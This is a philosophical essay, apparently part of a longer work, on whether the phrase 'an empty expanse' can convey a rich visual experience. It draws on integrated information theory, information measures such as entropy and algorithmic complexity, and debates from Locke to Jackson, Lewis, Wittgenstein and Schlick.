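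Illusionists about richness think people merely judge their experience to be full of detail. Giron, Lau and Knotts come close to this view. They argue that the brain is unlikely to supply actual color detail at every point in the periphery, and that if people think they see it, their introspection is unreliable. Decades of research show that people confidently invent explanations of their own behavior, so it would not be very surprising if they invented some of their visual detail too.

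Haun and colleagues reply that an illusory experience is still an experience. Someone who sees color where the screen is gray is wrong about the screen, but still experiences the color. Haun and colleagues also find a merely statistical experience inconceivable. For someone looking at an array of dots, it would apparently consist of three or four colored discs and a feeling that there were probably others, each perhaps red or perhaps blue.

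The first reply works against anyone who infers what people experience from what is on the screen, but it does not help if the mistake is in the judgment itself, since a person can believe a crossword is fully solved without having read the answers. The second reply is weaker against Stazicker, who holds that seeing something as reddish is a unified experience and does not feel like a list of possible shades.

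Illusionists try to explain why people think their experience is so rich, but most people think the experience of an empty, dark field is simple, which is why two words seem enough to describe it. Here, Tononi and Boly are the ones who say the ordinary judgment is mistaken. Haun and colleagues advise trusting what people say about their experience. That advice therefore supports the rich view less for an empty field than for a busy street.

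Tononi and Boly can answer that the ordinary judgment is incomplete rather than false, because people readily agree, when asked, that the field has a left, a right and a middle. Alternatively, the structure may be there but hidden. In *The hidden structure of consciousness*, Forti (2024) hypothesizes that even simple visual experiences have parts that are not apparent, arranged as spatial contents nested inside one another. If the parts are not apparent, nobody can confirm them just by looking into the dark. At present, introspection gives good support to the claim that an empty expanse contains a left, a right and a few overlapping regions, but the claim that it contains an immense number of spots depends on a theory of what makes space feel extended.

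## How can two words convey so much?

If Haun and Tononi are right, a dark, objectless field contains an immense number of spots. A two-word phrase could still convey all of that, because the listener can supply most of what a message conveys.

### Naming an experience on a shared list

Two people who have had the same 1,024 experiences could keep identical numbered lists of them, with a faint click as entry 12, an afternoon at a crowded fair as entry 13, and an empty expanse as entry 14. If every entry is equally likely to come up, one person can tell the other which one they mean with ten yes-or-no answers, or 10 bits, because each answer halves the list and ten halvings leave one entry. The click therefore takes as many bits as the fair. Doubling the length of the list would add one bit to each message, but making the entries richer would add none.

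Claude Shannon made this idea precise in 1948, in a mathematical theory of communication. With the best possible code, a message with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. An experience that came up half the time would take one bit, and one that came up once in a million times would take about twenty. The average over all the possible values of a variable X is its entropy:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

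For the shared list, H(X) is 10 bits. The conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains when someone knows Y. If each entry has its own name, H(X|Y) is zero once the listener hears the name. Nothing is lost in Shannon's sense, but the listener was uncertain only about which entry the speaker meant.

The phrase "an empty expanse" has 16 characters, counting the spaces, so at eight bits per character it takes up 128 bits. Picking one entry from the list of 1,024 requires only ten. Suppose 32 of the entries are empty expanses of different kinds, including the flat wall, the curved hollow and the mist that Metzger's observers described. The phrase then narrows 1,024 possibilities to 32, which conveys five of the ten bits. A few more words, such as "dark", "misty" and "far away", might supply the other five, still without mentioning any spots.

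A feature shared by every experience on the list can't help anyone tell them apart, so it adds no bits to a message. If every experience on the list were visual, and every visual experience contained extended space, then the spots and their overlaps would add no bits, however many there were. This is probably the best argument for Tononi and Boly's explanation of why two words seem enough. People never have to convey what all their visual experiences have in common, so they never find out how long it would take. But for the same reason, Shannon information can't measure the kind of richness Tononi and Boly have in mind.

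### The torn Jell-O box

A different measure, algorithmic complexity, applies to a single pattern and needs no list of alternatives. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set it out in 1965. The complexity of a pattern x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { length(z) : running program z prints x }

The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is useless, the program can ignore it, so extra information never makes the task harder.

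Suppose a complete record of the afternoon at the fair is entry 13 in a list. A program that reproduces the record from the number 13 alone has to be about as long as the record itself, because the number contains no information about the fair. If the program also receives the list, it only has to look up entry 13. Nearly all of the information is in the list, which in a real conversation corresponds to the listener's memory.

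In *Quining Qualia* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls how spies in the Rosenberg case used a Jell-O box torn in two so that strangers could recognize each other by fitting the pieces together. The torn edge is too intricate to describe easily, so the practical way to specify its shape is to hold up the other piece and say "the shape that fits this". A full description of one edge would be long, but someone who already has the other edge needs almost nothing more.

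Dennett suggests that experiences may be hard to describe only in this practical way, and that a person's ability to recognize them may play the part of the cardboard. The words "an empty expanse" could then be a simple token for something very complex that the listener can already recognize.

The token would be just as simple, though, if someone had cut the box in a straight line instead of tearing it. Spies wouldn't do this, because any two straight edges fit together, but "a straight cut" would describe the edge completely. An empty expanse might be like the torn edge or like the cut one.

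### A blank grid and a random one

An 8 by 8 grid of cells, each either on or off, shows why the choice of measure matters. A program can print a blank grid, with every cell off, from an instruction like "write 0 sixty-four times". A random grid, with each cell set by a coin toss, usually can't be described much more briefly than by listing all 64 tosses. This is because there are 2⁶⁴ possible grids but fewer than 2⁵⁴ programs shorter than 54 bits, so fewer than one grid in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

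With so few cells, the fixed overhead of writing any program obscures the comparison. The difference is much clearer with a million cells, where one short instruction still describes the blank grid but describing a random grid typically takes about a million bits.

Yet the rectangular spots and their overlaps are the same in both 8 by 8 grids, because they don't depend on which cells are on.

| | Blank grid | Random grid |
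|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic complexity | Very low | Usually close to 64 bits |
| Rectangular spots | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Shannon information, if coin tosses set every cell | 64 bits | 64 bits |

A code for the source in the last row needs 64 bits even for the blank grid, because someone tossing coins is exactly as likely to get 64 tails as any other particular sequence. If the source only ever produced blank grids, the code would need zero bits.

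### Could a short rule say everything?

Someone who doubts that an empty expanse is rich can point to how briefly a blank grid can be described. The sentence "Take an 8 by 8 grid, count every rectangle as a spot, and say that two spots overlap if they share a cell" determines all 1,296 spots and how the spots in each of the 839,160 pairs are related. Changing 8 to 8,000 would greatly increase these numbers but add only a few digits to the sentence.

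If experienced space is like this, the two words "empty expanse" describe it almost completely. "Expanse" names the rule, and "empty" adds that the field is the same all over. The listener would still have to know what rule "expanse" stands for, but explaining it might take a paragraph rather than an endless list of spots.

The same argument applies to the structures that IIT describes. Anyone who knows how the units of a system respond to one another, and which of them are on, can in principle calculate every distinction and relation by a fixed procedure. For Haun and Tononi's row of eight silent units, a complete description would be the wiring rule, the words "all off" and the procedure. For a system of 1,024 units, Tononi and Boly give an upper limit of about 2 to the power of 2¹⁰²⁴ relations. But if the influence of each unit on each other unit determines how the system behaves, a table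 of about a million numbers would be enough to calculate them all. A brain's wiring is much larger and less regular, so describing it would take a very long time, though a negligible one compared with listing the relations.

Tononi's side can answer that compressibility does not measure how much content is present, drawing on *Shannon information and integrated information* by Alireza Zaeemzadeh and Giulio Tononi. When engineers compress a message, they treat dependence among its parts as redundancy and remove it. In IIT, groups of units that depend on one another can contribute distinctions and relations of their own. Each of these has a value of integrated information, and the amount of content is the sum of those values, regardless of the message's length. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also set algorithmic complexity aside because it relies on a program that an outside observer uses to interpret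 the pattern, whereas an experience exists for the person having it.

A short phrase can describe something very large, as when a builder orders "a million identical bricks". But the skeptic objects that overlaps add nothing to the total, just as two bricks weigh no more side by side than they do apart. IIT holds that relations do add to the total, and the main reason to believe this is the theory's claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure. The answer therefore shows that IIT is consistent, but gives the skeptic no new reason to accept its count.

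A somewhat better reply is that algorithmic complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi acknowledge that nobody can feasibly work out the full structure of a large system. A person could know the rule for a huge grid and never think of more than a few of its consequences. If a viewer experiences all the overlaps at once, viewing the field gives that person something that knowing the rule does not. This is fair, but it assumes that the viewer does experience them all at once, which the skeptic disputes.

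The skeptic's measure is more useful for the narrower question of how much a speaker needs to say. A speaker can leave out whatever the listener already knows or can work out.

Supporters of IIT use compression themselves when they study the brain. Tononi and Boly describe a brain-imaging study that used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure of how far a record can be shortened by reusing patterns that have already occurred. Activity in the cortex was most varied when people watched a movie, less varied when its order was scrambled, and least varied when they watched television noise, even though random noise is about the hardest kind of picture to compress. Tononi and Boly distinguish this variation over time from the structure of a single experience, so they are not contradicting themselves. But the result suggests that we shouldn't judge the complexity of someone's brain activity from the complexity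 of the screen, even when the screen is blank.

### In what sense is darkness informative?

Earlier statements of IIT described even pure darkness as informative, because it differs from an immense number of other possible experiences. Calling this "information" can make IIT seem to offer a quicker argument for richness. The neuroscientist Romain Brette criticized this use of the word in 2022. One reason to object is that it seems odd for what darkness is like to depend on experiences that someone sitting in the dark isn't having, such as seeing a sunset or a crowded room.

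In the same debate, Albantakis (2022) explained that IIT's axiom of information is more basic than critics assume. The axiom is that an experience is specific rather than generic, and it doesn't require the person to have access to anything. An experience of darkness satisfies the axiom by being that particular experience, even if the person doesn't compare the darkness with anything else.

That makes the axiom easier to accept but less useful as evidence for richness, because the faint click on the shared list is as specific as the afternoon at the fair. To show that darkness contains a great deal, IIT has to rely on the causal structure it attributes to the brain.

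That structure still depends on alternatives, because its causal powers depend on how the units would behave in states they are not in now. This is less mysterious than an experience depending on other experiences. Similarly, a dry sugar cube is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it there.

### How experience turns into a report

Ji and colleagues measure richness in bits, so their model leads to a different view of the empty field. They describe the activity of a population of neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As the activity changes, the point follows a path, or trajectory. Some of these paths lead to *attractors*, patterns that nearby activity drifts towards and tends to stay in, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. The Necker cube, an ambiguous line drawing, shows what this might be like. People see it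 in one of two orientations, never a mixture, and the switch between them is sudden.

An attractor can serve as a label for many slightly different patterns. Ji and colleagues cite recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, where small groups of neurons switched abruptly among one to three distinct response patterns. A code that recorded only which patterns had occurred left out most of the detail, but a simple classifier could still use it to identify the sounds 86.2% of the time, compared with 87.3% when it used the full activity.

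In the model, X is the path that activity takes through working memory, A is the attractor where it ends, S is the conscious experience and M is the spoken message. The richness of the experience is H(S), and its ineffability is H(S|M), the uncertainty about the experience that remains when someone knows the message. Ji and colleagues assume that X determines S, but that S may leave out some of X's detail.

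The first loss happens when different paths end in the same attractor. Suppose there are eight equally likely paths and four of them lead to each of two attractors. Then H(X) is 3 bits, H(A) is 1 bit, and someone who knows only the attractor is missing 2 bits. The general formula is:

H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A)

Ji and colleagues connect this with global workspace theory, which holds that brain activity reaches the systems for speech and long-term memory only if it is strong enough and lasts long enough, perhaps a tenth of a second. The parts of the brain that produce speech would then receive the attractor but not the fleeting states that lead to it. Ji and colleagues do not decide whether those states are conscious. If they are, people experience more than they can pass on to speech.

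The second loss happens when a person puts the attractor into words. A person who reports seeing a fat cat leaves out its color, its pose and the room around it. Since the message depends only on the attractor, it can't contain more information about the experience than the attractor does, so H(S|M) is at least as large as H(S|A). Some loss is likely even if the experience consists only of the attractor. Ji and colleagues point out that a message of n characters takes at most 8n bits, whereas a brain state involves up to about 100 billion neurons.

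*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* makes a similar comparison with rates. It estimates that the optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, more than 50,000 times the roughly 190 that reading delivers. But these figures are capacities, and the nerve and the brain may carry much less in a particular case. If a million nerve fibers all signal the same level of darkness, their combined message could be very short.

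### From one person to another

Ji and colleagues switch to algorithmic complexity when a second person is involved. In their example, Bob almost always thinks of Beethoven when Alice thinks and talks about tennis. The conditional entropy is low because each thought is a reliable sign of the other. But Bob has not understood Alice, and reconstructing her thought about tennis from his thought about Beethoven would take a lot of further information.

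Ji and colleagues begin with a blank-slate listener, who has the message but no relevant knowledge or experience, and who would need K(s|m) bits to reconstruct Alice's experience s from the message m. For a short message, that number is usually very large, because the words are only arbitrarily connected to the brain states behind them. It is still finite, so Ji and colleagues conclude that experiences are describable in principle even to a blank slate. *Wanting to Be Understood*, by contrast, claims that the feel of an English breakfast contains more raw information than the whole lexicon could encode. But if that information is finite, enough words could encode it, since people can always add more. By "describable", however, Ji and colleagues mean that the listener could recover a list of numbers representing the experience. They have not shown that the listener would then know what the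 experience was like.

A typical listener is much better off. Bob's brain resembles Alice's because they share an evolutionary history and, to some extent, a culture and surroundings. Ji and colleagues derive a limit on how much information Bob lacks on average:

average K(s|m, p_Bob) ≤ H(S|m) + K(p_Alice|p_Bob) + c

Here p_Alice and p_Bob describe the probabilities of different states in each person's brain. H(S|m) is the uncertainty that the message would leave even for someone who knew Alice's brain perfectly. K(p_Alice|p_Bob) is the number of bits needed to get from a description of Bob's brain to a description of Alice's, and c is a constant. If the two brains were identical, K(p_Alice|p_Bob) would be close to zero. The more they differ, the higher the limit.

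Ji and colleagues say that this supports the common intuition that we can communicate our experiences better to people who are like us. They also apply it to Mary, Frank Jackson's fictional scientist who has never seen color. But the formula sets only an upper limit on the loss, so very different brains don't necessarily lose a great deal. The formula does imply that the two brains must be very different if a great deal is lost and the message would have left little doubt for someone who knew Alice's brain.

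A second limit is that no listener needs much more information than K(s), the amount it takes to describe the experience from scratch. If an experience is simple enough, even a very unusual listener can recover it from a short description.

### What follows for an empty field

This second ceiling matters most for an empty expanse. If the experience is as regular as the blank grid, K(s) is small, so there is little information to lose. By this measure, it would be among the easiest experiences to convey, however many overlapping spots it contains.

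The model does not show that the experience is so regular. Ji and colleagues count associations, such as red seeming warm and aggressive, as part of the richness of an experience. People who looked into a Ganzfeld described floating, dizziness and a sea of colored light, and such feelings vary from person to person. They would take many bits to describe because nobody could derive them from a rule about space. So on this model, the irregular and personal parts of the experience are hard to convey. This is almost the reverse of Tononi and Boly's view, in which the experience is rich mainly because of a structure that all sighted people share.

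Ji and colleagues also suggest why people feel that words leave something out. Many different paths can end in the same attractor, and the attractor may carry an estimate of how many do, and therefore of how much detail has been lost. People could then correctly report that they saw more than they can say, without being able to say what else they saw. This seems plausible for someone who has just glimpsed a crowded platform. But hardly anyone feels that "an empty expanse" leaves much out. If people can sense how much detail is lost, this is some evidence that the phrase loses little.

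It is weak evidence, partly because the proposed estimate is speculative. *Now is the time* says that the whole attempt to model ineffability as lost information is tentative. Tononi and Boly could also reply that such an estimate would detect only differences between states. If the structure of space is the same in every state, people would not notice that their words had left it out.

### Messages and meanings

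Zaeemzadeh and Tononi think counting bits is the wrong way to measure what a listener understands. In their main example, Alice sees that the house is on fire, worries about her cat and texts Bob, who then imagines the house on fire. Shannon's theory covers the text, including how probable it was, how short it could have been and whether it arrived intact. They think the meaning is in Alice's and Bob's experiences, so Alice has conveyed it only to the extent that his experience is structured like hers.

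Communication can fail even when both people are conscious and every letter arrives. If Bob can't read the language, he experiences the letters and little more. A reliable connection between two people's thoughts is not enough either. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi imagine a case in which the listener hears and thinks "tang" whenever the speaker thinks and says "gnat". An engineer would find the connection perfect, but the two meanings are unrelated.

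This is the same problem as with tennis and Beethoven, but the proposed solutions differ. Ji and colleagues would ask how many more bits Bob needs to reconstruct Alice's experience. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi would compare the two causal structures directly. They admit that this is not easy, since it requires working out enormous structures and then finding the best way to match them. Their proposal explains what successful communication would be, but nobody can yet use it to measure how well the phrase "an empty expanse" conveys the experience.

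Someone who reads the two-word phrase at a kitchen table already sees extended space, with a kettle and some chairs in it. If IIT is right, part of the reader's experience already has much the same structure as the speaker's experience of an empty expanse. The phrase only has to make the reader think of space without the kettle and the chairs. It would be misleading to say that the two words convey the countless spots in that space, because the reader's experience already included them.

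IIT makes this distinction with a triggering coefficient, which measures how far an outside stimulus caused the brain's current state. If we count only what the words cause, they may convey rather little, even if the reader's resulting experience is immensely rich.

Some readers may also understand the phrase without imagining anything. *Wanting to Be Understood* holds that an explanation ordinarily has to let the audience "grasp" a pattern, not relive the experience. Suppose one reader imagines a dark field and another only understands that the speaker saw darkness and no objects. Both can answer the same questions about what the speaker saw. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's account implies that the first reader has received more of the meaning, because only that reader's experience resembles the speaker's, but many people would say that both understood the phrase equally well. The disagreement matters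 most for listeners who have never experienced anything like an empty expanse, because they might grasp the description but would have no similar experience to recall.

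## Must the listener have had the experience?

Tononi and Boly attribute the success of two words to what the listener already knows. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether only people who have had the right experience can understand some words, usually using colors and tastes as examples.

### Pineapples, trumpets and a missing blue

John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that no definition can capture a simple idea, meaning one without parts, such as the idea of a color or a taste. He held that to define a word is to show its meaning with several other words that are not synonyms for it. Each of these words stands for its own idea, so together they can only represent something with parts. Locke challenged anyone who disagreed to convey the taste of a pineapple in words. A speaker can compare it to tastes the listener remembers,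 but this only brings those other tastes to mind.

Locke's best-known example is a studious blind man who had worked hard to understand the names of colors, with help from books and friends. One day the man boasted that he now knew what "scarlet" meant, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke thought that words could convey a complex idea, unlike a simple one, to someone who already had the simple ideas that make it up. Someone who knows the colors but has never seen a rainbow can understand what one is from a description of the colors' shape, size, position and order. A blind person, who knows shape by touch but has no idea of color, can learn from words what a statue is but not what a picture is. In Locke's story, a painter and a sculptor ask a blind man to judge whose art is better. He runs his hands over the statue and admires it. They then guide his hands across the painting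 and tell him that he is touching the forehead, the eyes and the nose. Since he feels only flat cloth, he declares that the painting must be the more wonderful work.

Locke counted space as a simple idea too, which people get from both sight and touch. If he was right, nobody can define it for a person who lacks it. The old definition of extension as having "parts outside parts" doesn't help, because "outside" is already a spatial word.

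But if Haun and Tononi are right that an expanse consists of countless overlapping spots, it is not simple, and Locke's reason for requiring acquaintance with it no longer applies. By his rule for complex ideas, a listener who had never experienced an expanse could understand a description of one if they already had the ideas of its parts. Those parts are spots, though, and every spot is itself a stretch of space, so a person with no experience of space would have none of these ideas. On this view, the listener still needs to have experienced some space, but not necessarily an empty expanse.

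David Hume's *Of the Origin of our Ideas* (1739) turned Locke's examples into a general rule that every simple idea first arises as a copy of an "impression", Hume's word for a sensation or feeling as it is experienced. His first piece of evidence was that impressions always come before the ideas that copy them, which is why people teach a child what scarlet is by showing the child something scarlet. His second was that people born blind or deaf lack the corresponding ideas, just as people with a good sense of taste have no idea of the taste of pineapple until they have eaten some.

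Hume then gave a counterexample to his own rule. Suppose someone has seen every color except one shade of blue. If all the other blues are laid out from darkest to lightest, this person will notice a larger jump where the missing shade should be. Hume thought most people would agree that this person could imagine the shade without having seen it. He dismissed the case as too unusual to change the rule.

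Even having had an experience does not guarantee that a word will bring all of it back. Hume had seen Paris, but he could not form an idea of it that showed all its streets and houses in their true proportions. If a dark field is as intricate as Haun and Tononi believe, someone who hears "an empty expanse" and remembers one may likewise recover only part of it.

### Knowing a thing and knowing truths about it

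The philosophical sense of "acquaintance" comes largely from Bertrand Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). People are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without relying on inference or on knowledge of truths about it. Someone looking at a brown table can learn that its color is rather dark, but Russell held that this truth adds nothing to their knowledge of the color itself, which they know "perfectly and completely" just by seeing it.

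Someone looking into a dark field could likewise know the experience completely without knowing whether it has a thousand parts or a billion. This fits Tononi and Boly's account, which requires people to be thoroughly familiar with something whose richness they have never noticed.

Russell distinguished knowledge by acquaintance from knowledge by description. Readers who never met Bismarck can still think of him by description, as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. Russell's basic principle is that people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with all its parts. Those parts include general ideas, such as whiteness or brotherhood, but need not include the thing described.

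A person who had never experienced an empty expanse could therefore think of it as "the experience people have when they look into a uniformly dark field". They could learn when it occurs, how long it lasts and who finds it unpleasant. For Russell, the great value of description is that it takes people beyond their private experience. The phrase can identify an experience for someone who has never had it, so acquaintance is needed, if at all, only to evoke the experience.

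### What Mary learns

The modern debate centers on Mary, a fictional scientist introduced by Frank Jackson in 1982. *Epiphenomenal Qualia* first describes another invented character, Fred, who sees two colors where everyone else sees one. Fred can sort ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time, but he cannot teach his friends the difference. Jackson argued that scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra color is like.

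Mary is in the friends' position with regard to ordinary red. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument as follows:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before her release, she does not know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them when she gets out.
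3. So there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

"Physical" here covers all of physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, as well as what causes what. Everyone agrees that Mary has a new experience when she first sees a tomato. The words "about other people" matter because Jackson's point is that she then realizes that other people's experiences had this feature all along. The argument does not depend on whether she could have imagined red, because if she already had all the facts, she would not have needed to imagine it.

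Jackson's target was physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. He came closest to addressing what words can convey when he answered an objection from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Churchland pointed out that Mary could also watch black-and-white lectures by someone who believes in nonphysical qualities, and she would still learn something on her release. Jackson agreed. She could learn from them that yellow differs from blue nearly as much as white differs from black, but not everything about either color. So the limit applies to lectures on any subject, physical or not, and a physicalist can accept it. Jackson later became a physicalist, and *Postscript on Qualia* no longer maintains that Mary learns something new about how things are.

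The philosopher David Lewis gave one of the main replies in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), using the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. People who have tasted it can recognize it, imagine it and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis held that knowing what Vegemite tastes like consists in having abilities like these. He did not count this knowledge as information, because it does not rule out any possibility about the world that was previously open.

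Lewis compared people to a machine that combines two devices, as a clock radio does. One device stores facts and reasons with them. The other makes a template of any pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. There is no reason to expect the machine to make a template from a stored description. When it encounters the pattern itself, it gains an ability but no information. In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz warns that almost everyone attributes to Lewis the stronger claim that knowing what an experience is like involves no knowledge of truths at all.

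Jackson replied by adding to Mary's story. After seeing her first tomato, Mary remembers a lecture about whether anyone can know other minds and starts to doubt that she has learned what other people experience. Her abilities stay the same while she wavers, so she must be worrying about a fact. This is a good objection, though Jackson admitted that he had no proof. A defender of Lewis can say that this fact is whether other people are like her, which she could already have wondered about in her room.

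If Lewis is right, the phrase "an empty expanse" cues listeners to imagine a dark field if they have the ability to do so. Listeners who lack that ability would miss no information, so it would be a mistake to ask how much information about the feeling the phrase leaves out.

Brian Loar, in "Phenomenal States" (1990), and David Papineau, in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), argued instead that Mary gains a new concept for a fact she already knew. An astronomer might know a great deal about the Morning Star and the Evening Star before discovering that they are the same planet. Similarly, Mary already knows in scientific terms what state people are in when they see red, and after her release she can also think of that state as "this kind of experience". Loar compared such concepts to the ability to recognize something as "one of those" without being able to describe it. Papineau held that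 people think about an experience in this way by having it or imagining it.

Jackson had already pointed out that Mary could not have worked out what red was like by reasoning harder from what she knew. Loar and Papineau can explain why, since nobody can deduce a conclusion without the concepts needed to state it. On their view, a person who had never experienced an expanse could know every fact about the experience and still be unable to think of it as other people do when they hear the phrase, and so would not fully understand the words.

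### A listener who has never experienced space

We can construct a similar case for space. Suppose that Nora has never experienced anything as extended. She experiences sounds, smells, moods and thoughts, but none of them seems to have a location. She has no visual field, and her body does not feel as if it has a size or shape. Her teachers tell her everything there is to tell about empty expanses. She learns geometry as algebra, in which a place is a list of numbers and a distance is calculated with a formula. She learns how the visual cortex is wired, what Metzger's observers said about the mist, and how Haun and Tononi define a region and a boundary. Then she gains sight while facing a uniformly dark screen.

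Anyone who thinks that Mary learns something will probably think that Nora does too. Mary knew black, white and gray, so she could think of red as another color. Nora has experienced nothing that similar to an expanse, though she may have experienced something loosely like it. In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson imagined a world of pure sound and suggested that the changing pitch of a constant "master-sound" could play a role like that of position. If Nora heard such a sound, she could understand "between" and "farther" as relations among pitches. Someone who agreed with Moritz Schlick that words convey structure but never content would say that she still lacked the content.

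Nora may not be possible. Tononi and Boly do not think every experience must be extended. They say they can conceive of experiences that do not feel extended in space, and even achieve them. But a meditator who loses all sense of space for ten minutes can still remember a lifetime of spatial experience, whereas Nora must never have had any. It is also hard to see how she could learn a language, since children learn words from people who hold things up and point to them, and feel their own mouths move as they speak. We can describe Nora without any obvious contradiction, but she is so unlike a human child that we should trust our intuitions about her less than our intuitions about Mary.

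Real listeners are rarely, if ever, in Nora's position, and Locke explained why this matters when he attacked the definitions of light and motion that medieval philosophers had taken from Aristotle. The definition of light is plainly useless, because reading it to a blind man would not tell him what light is. The definition of motion is just as bad, but this is harder to see because it "escapes this way of trial". People get the idea of motion from touch as well as sight, so there is nobody who lacks the idea to test the definition on.

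Locke thought that people got the idea of space from the same two senses, so his remark also applies to "an empty expanse". People find out what "scarlet" leaves unsaid by talking to someone who has never seen it. Everyone they could talk to about an "expanse" has experienced space, so they never see the word fail to convey the experience. This is a good explanation of why nobody notices what the word leaves unsaid. But ordinary conversations would go just as smoothly if the words could convey the experience to someone who had never had it, so their smoothness supports neither side.

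### Pointing instead of describing

People who cannot describe something can often point to it. John McDowell relied on this in *Mind and World* (1994) to answer the objection that color experience is too fine-grained for our concepts to capture. People can distinguish far more shades than they have names for. But someone looking at a paint chart can pick out an exact shade by saying "that shade", because the chart supplies the detail that the words lack. McDowell added that to have a concept of the shade, the person must be able to keep it in mind for at least a short time afterwards.

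Locke similarly said that the only way to teach a simple idea is to put the right object in front of the learner's senses. For this to work, the listener has to see the same color chart in similar light and realize that the speaker means the sample's color, not its shape, so saying "that shade" over the telephone is useless.

An empty expanse is hard to point to, because a finger would put an object in it and would be invisible in complete darkness. Two people standing in the same dark hall could still say "it's like this". When they are apart, "an empty expanse" may work by appealing to the listener's memory, meaning roughly "the sort of thing you have seen too", though nobody checks whether the two memories match. Even people in the same situation may have different experiences, as the conflicting reports from Gibson and Waddell's observers suggest.

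### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) challenges the idea that words for experiences depend on private acquaintance. Suppose everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and people say they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. If the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, that use could not be to name the thing in the box, and the box's contents would be irrelevant to it.

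On this view, people understand "an empty expanse" because they have learned when to say it. They apply it to deserts, calm seas and dark halls, they correct children who apply it to a crowded street, and they know what to expect when someone else uses it. If this public practice is enough to explain why the phrase works, Tononi and Boly do not need to assume that each listener has had a similar private experience. How two words convey so much would also not be mysterious, because they would not be conveying anything private.

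One reply is that Mary already knows how people use the word "red" and could use it correctly, yet still doesn't know what red is like. A follower of Wittgenstein can point out that her new knowledge also shows in her public behavior, since after her release she can pick out ripe tomatoes by sight.

This suggests a better reply, which is that experiences, unlike the beetles, affect what people do and say. Cohen's observers had the same light in front of them throughout, but some first described a fog and later said that they felt blind. Their descriptions changed because their experience had changed. A person who has been through this can warn others about it, recognize it the second time and reject a wrong description of it. Someone who has only learned when other people say "I feel blind" would do these things less well. If so, having had an experience helps people communicate about it.

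However, the reply shows only that the contents of two boxes have similar effects, not that they feel the same. Wittgenstein's example is compatible with the theory of meaning that Tononi and Boly defend, but it undermines any attempt to support the theory by pointing out that people understand one another when they talk about empty space.

### This very experience, or one like it

*Knowing What It Is Like*, by the philosopher Yuri Cath (2024), calls the strict view the "experience condition", which holds that people know what it is like to do something only if they have done it themselves. Many people find this obvious, and Cath quotes a Smokey Robinson song that expresses the same idea, but most knowledge doesn't require experience of this kind. For example, Cath knows that houses are overpriced without ever having had an overpriced house.

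The experience condition is too strict for "an empty expanse". Few people have sat in a Ganzfeld, yet most have some idea of what the phrase means. They have seen cloudless skies and dark bedrooms, and they can imagine a room without its furniture or a sky without a horizon. Hume accepted something similar for complex ideas, since he could imagine a city with gold pavements and ruby walls though he had never seen one. His missing shade of blue suggests that people can sometimes imagine even a simple quality they have never experienced, if they have experienced very similar ones.

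Lewis conceded that a person might learn the taste of Vegemite without eating any, if someone artificially produced the experience or "counterfeit traces of it". Cath explains that, on Lewis's account, a person could in principle have the relevant abilities without ever having had the experience, although people normally need the experience to get them. On this account, the listener must be able to imagine and recognize an expanse, and seeing one is only the usual way of learning to do so.

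This ability has limits. Jackson describes Thomas Nagel's claim about bats as a claim about extrapolation. People can work out what an unfamiliar blue would look like, but bats are too unlike us for anyone to work out what being one is like. An empty expanse is much closer to ordinary experience than a bat's life is. Even so, people who tried to imagine a Ganzfeld from memories of clear skies would probably not think of a fog that seems to enter the body, or of the feeling that sight itself has stopped.

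Cath argues that this kind of knowledge comes in degrees, so people can have partial knowledge of experiences they have not had. That seems true of most people who understand the phrase "an empty expanse". They know roughly what kind of experience it describes, but they would still learn something from looking at a blank screen for half an hour.

The weaker version of the acquaintance claim is therefore more plausible. It requires only that the listener has had experiences similar enough to imagine an expanse from. These probably have to include some experience of extended space, which touch may be enough to provide. Locke's blind man knew the shape of the statue from running his hands over it, but he felt it one part after another, whereas a dark field seems to be present all at once. Someone who knew space only by touch might have had all the experiences needed to imagine an expanse without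 ever having combined them.

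## Could a complete account of its structure replace the experience?

If words can capture any experience completely, the experience of an expanse looks like the best candidate. An expanse has parts, and a speaker can state exactly which lie inside which, whereas someone explaining red soon runs out of things to say because red doesn't seem to have parts. But even if an author described every spot in a dark field and every relation among the spots, a reader who understood the whole account might not know what the expanse was like.

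### Schlick's green leaf

A reader with a complete account of the structure would still be missing something, according to Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle of philosophers. In *Form and Content*, three lectures he gave in London in 1932, Schlick argued that language conveys only structure. If two people agree on a position in a room for each letter of the alphabet, one of them can communicate all of Shakespeare's plays by moving a chair around. The order of the positions determines the message, and it makes no difference what the chair is made of.

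Schlick then considered a green leaf on his desk. He could tell an absent listener that its green was bluer than the blotting paper's and darker than something he had seen the day before. Sentences like these give the green a place in the system of colors, which he called its structure. He called whatever has that structure its *content*. Nobody can describe the content to a person born blind, and Schlick thought people knew this without having to try.

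Schlick took the same view of space. Blind people can learn by touch exactly the geometry that sighted people learn by sight, but he held that visual and tactile extension are "incomparably different contents". A blind geometer could therefore have a complete account of the structure of a dark field and still lack the visual content.

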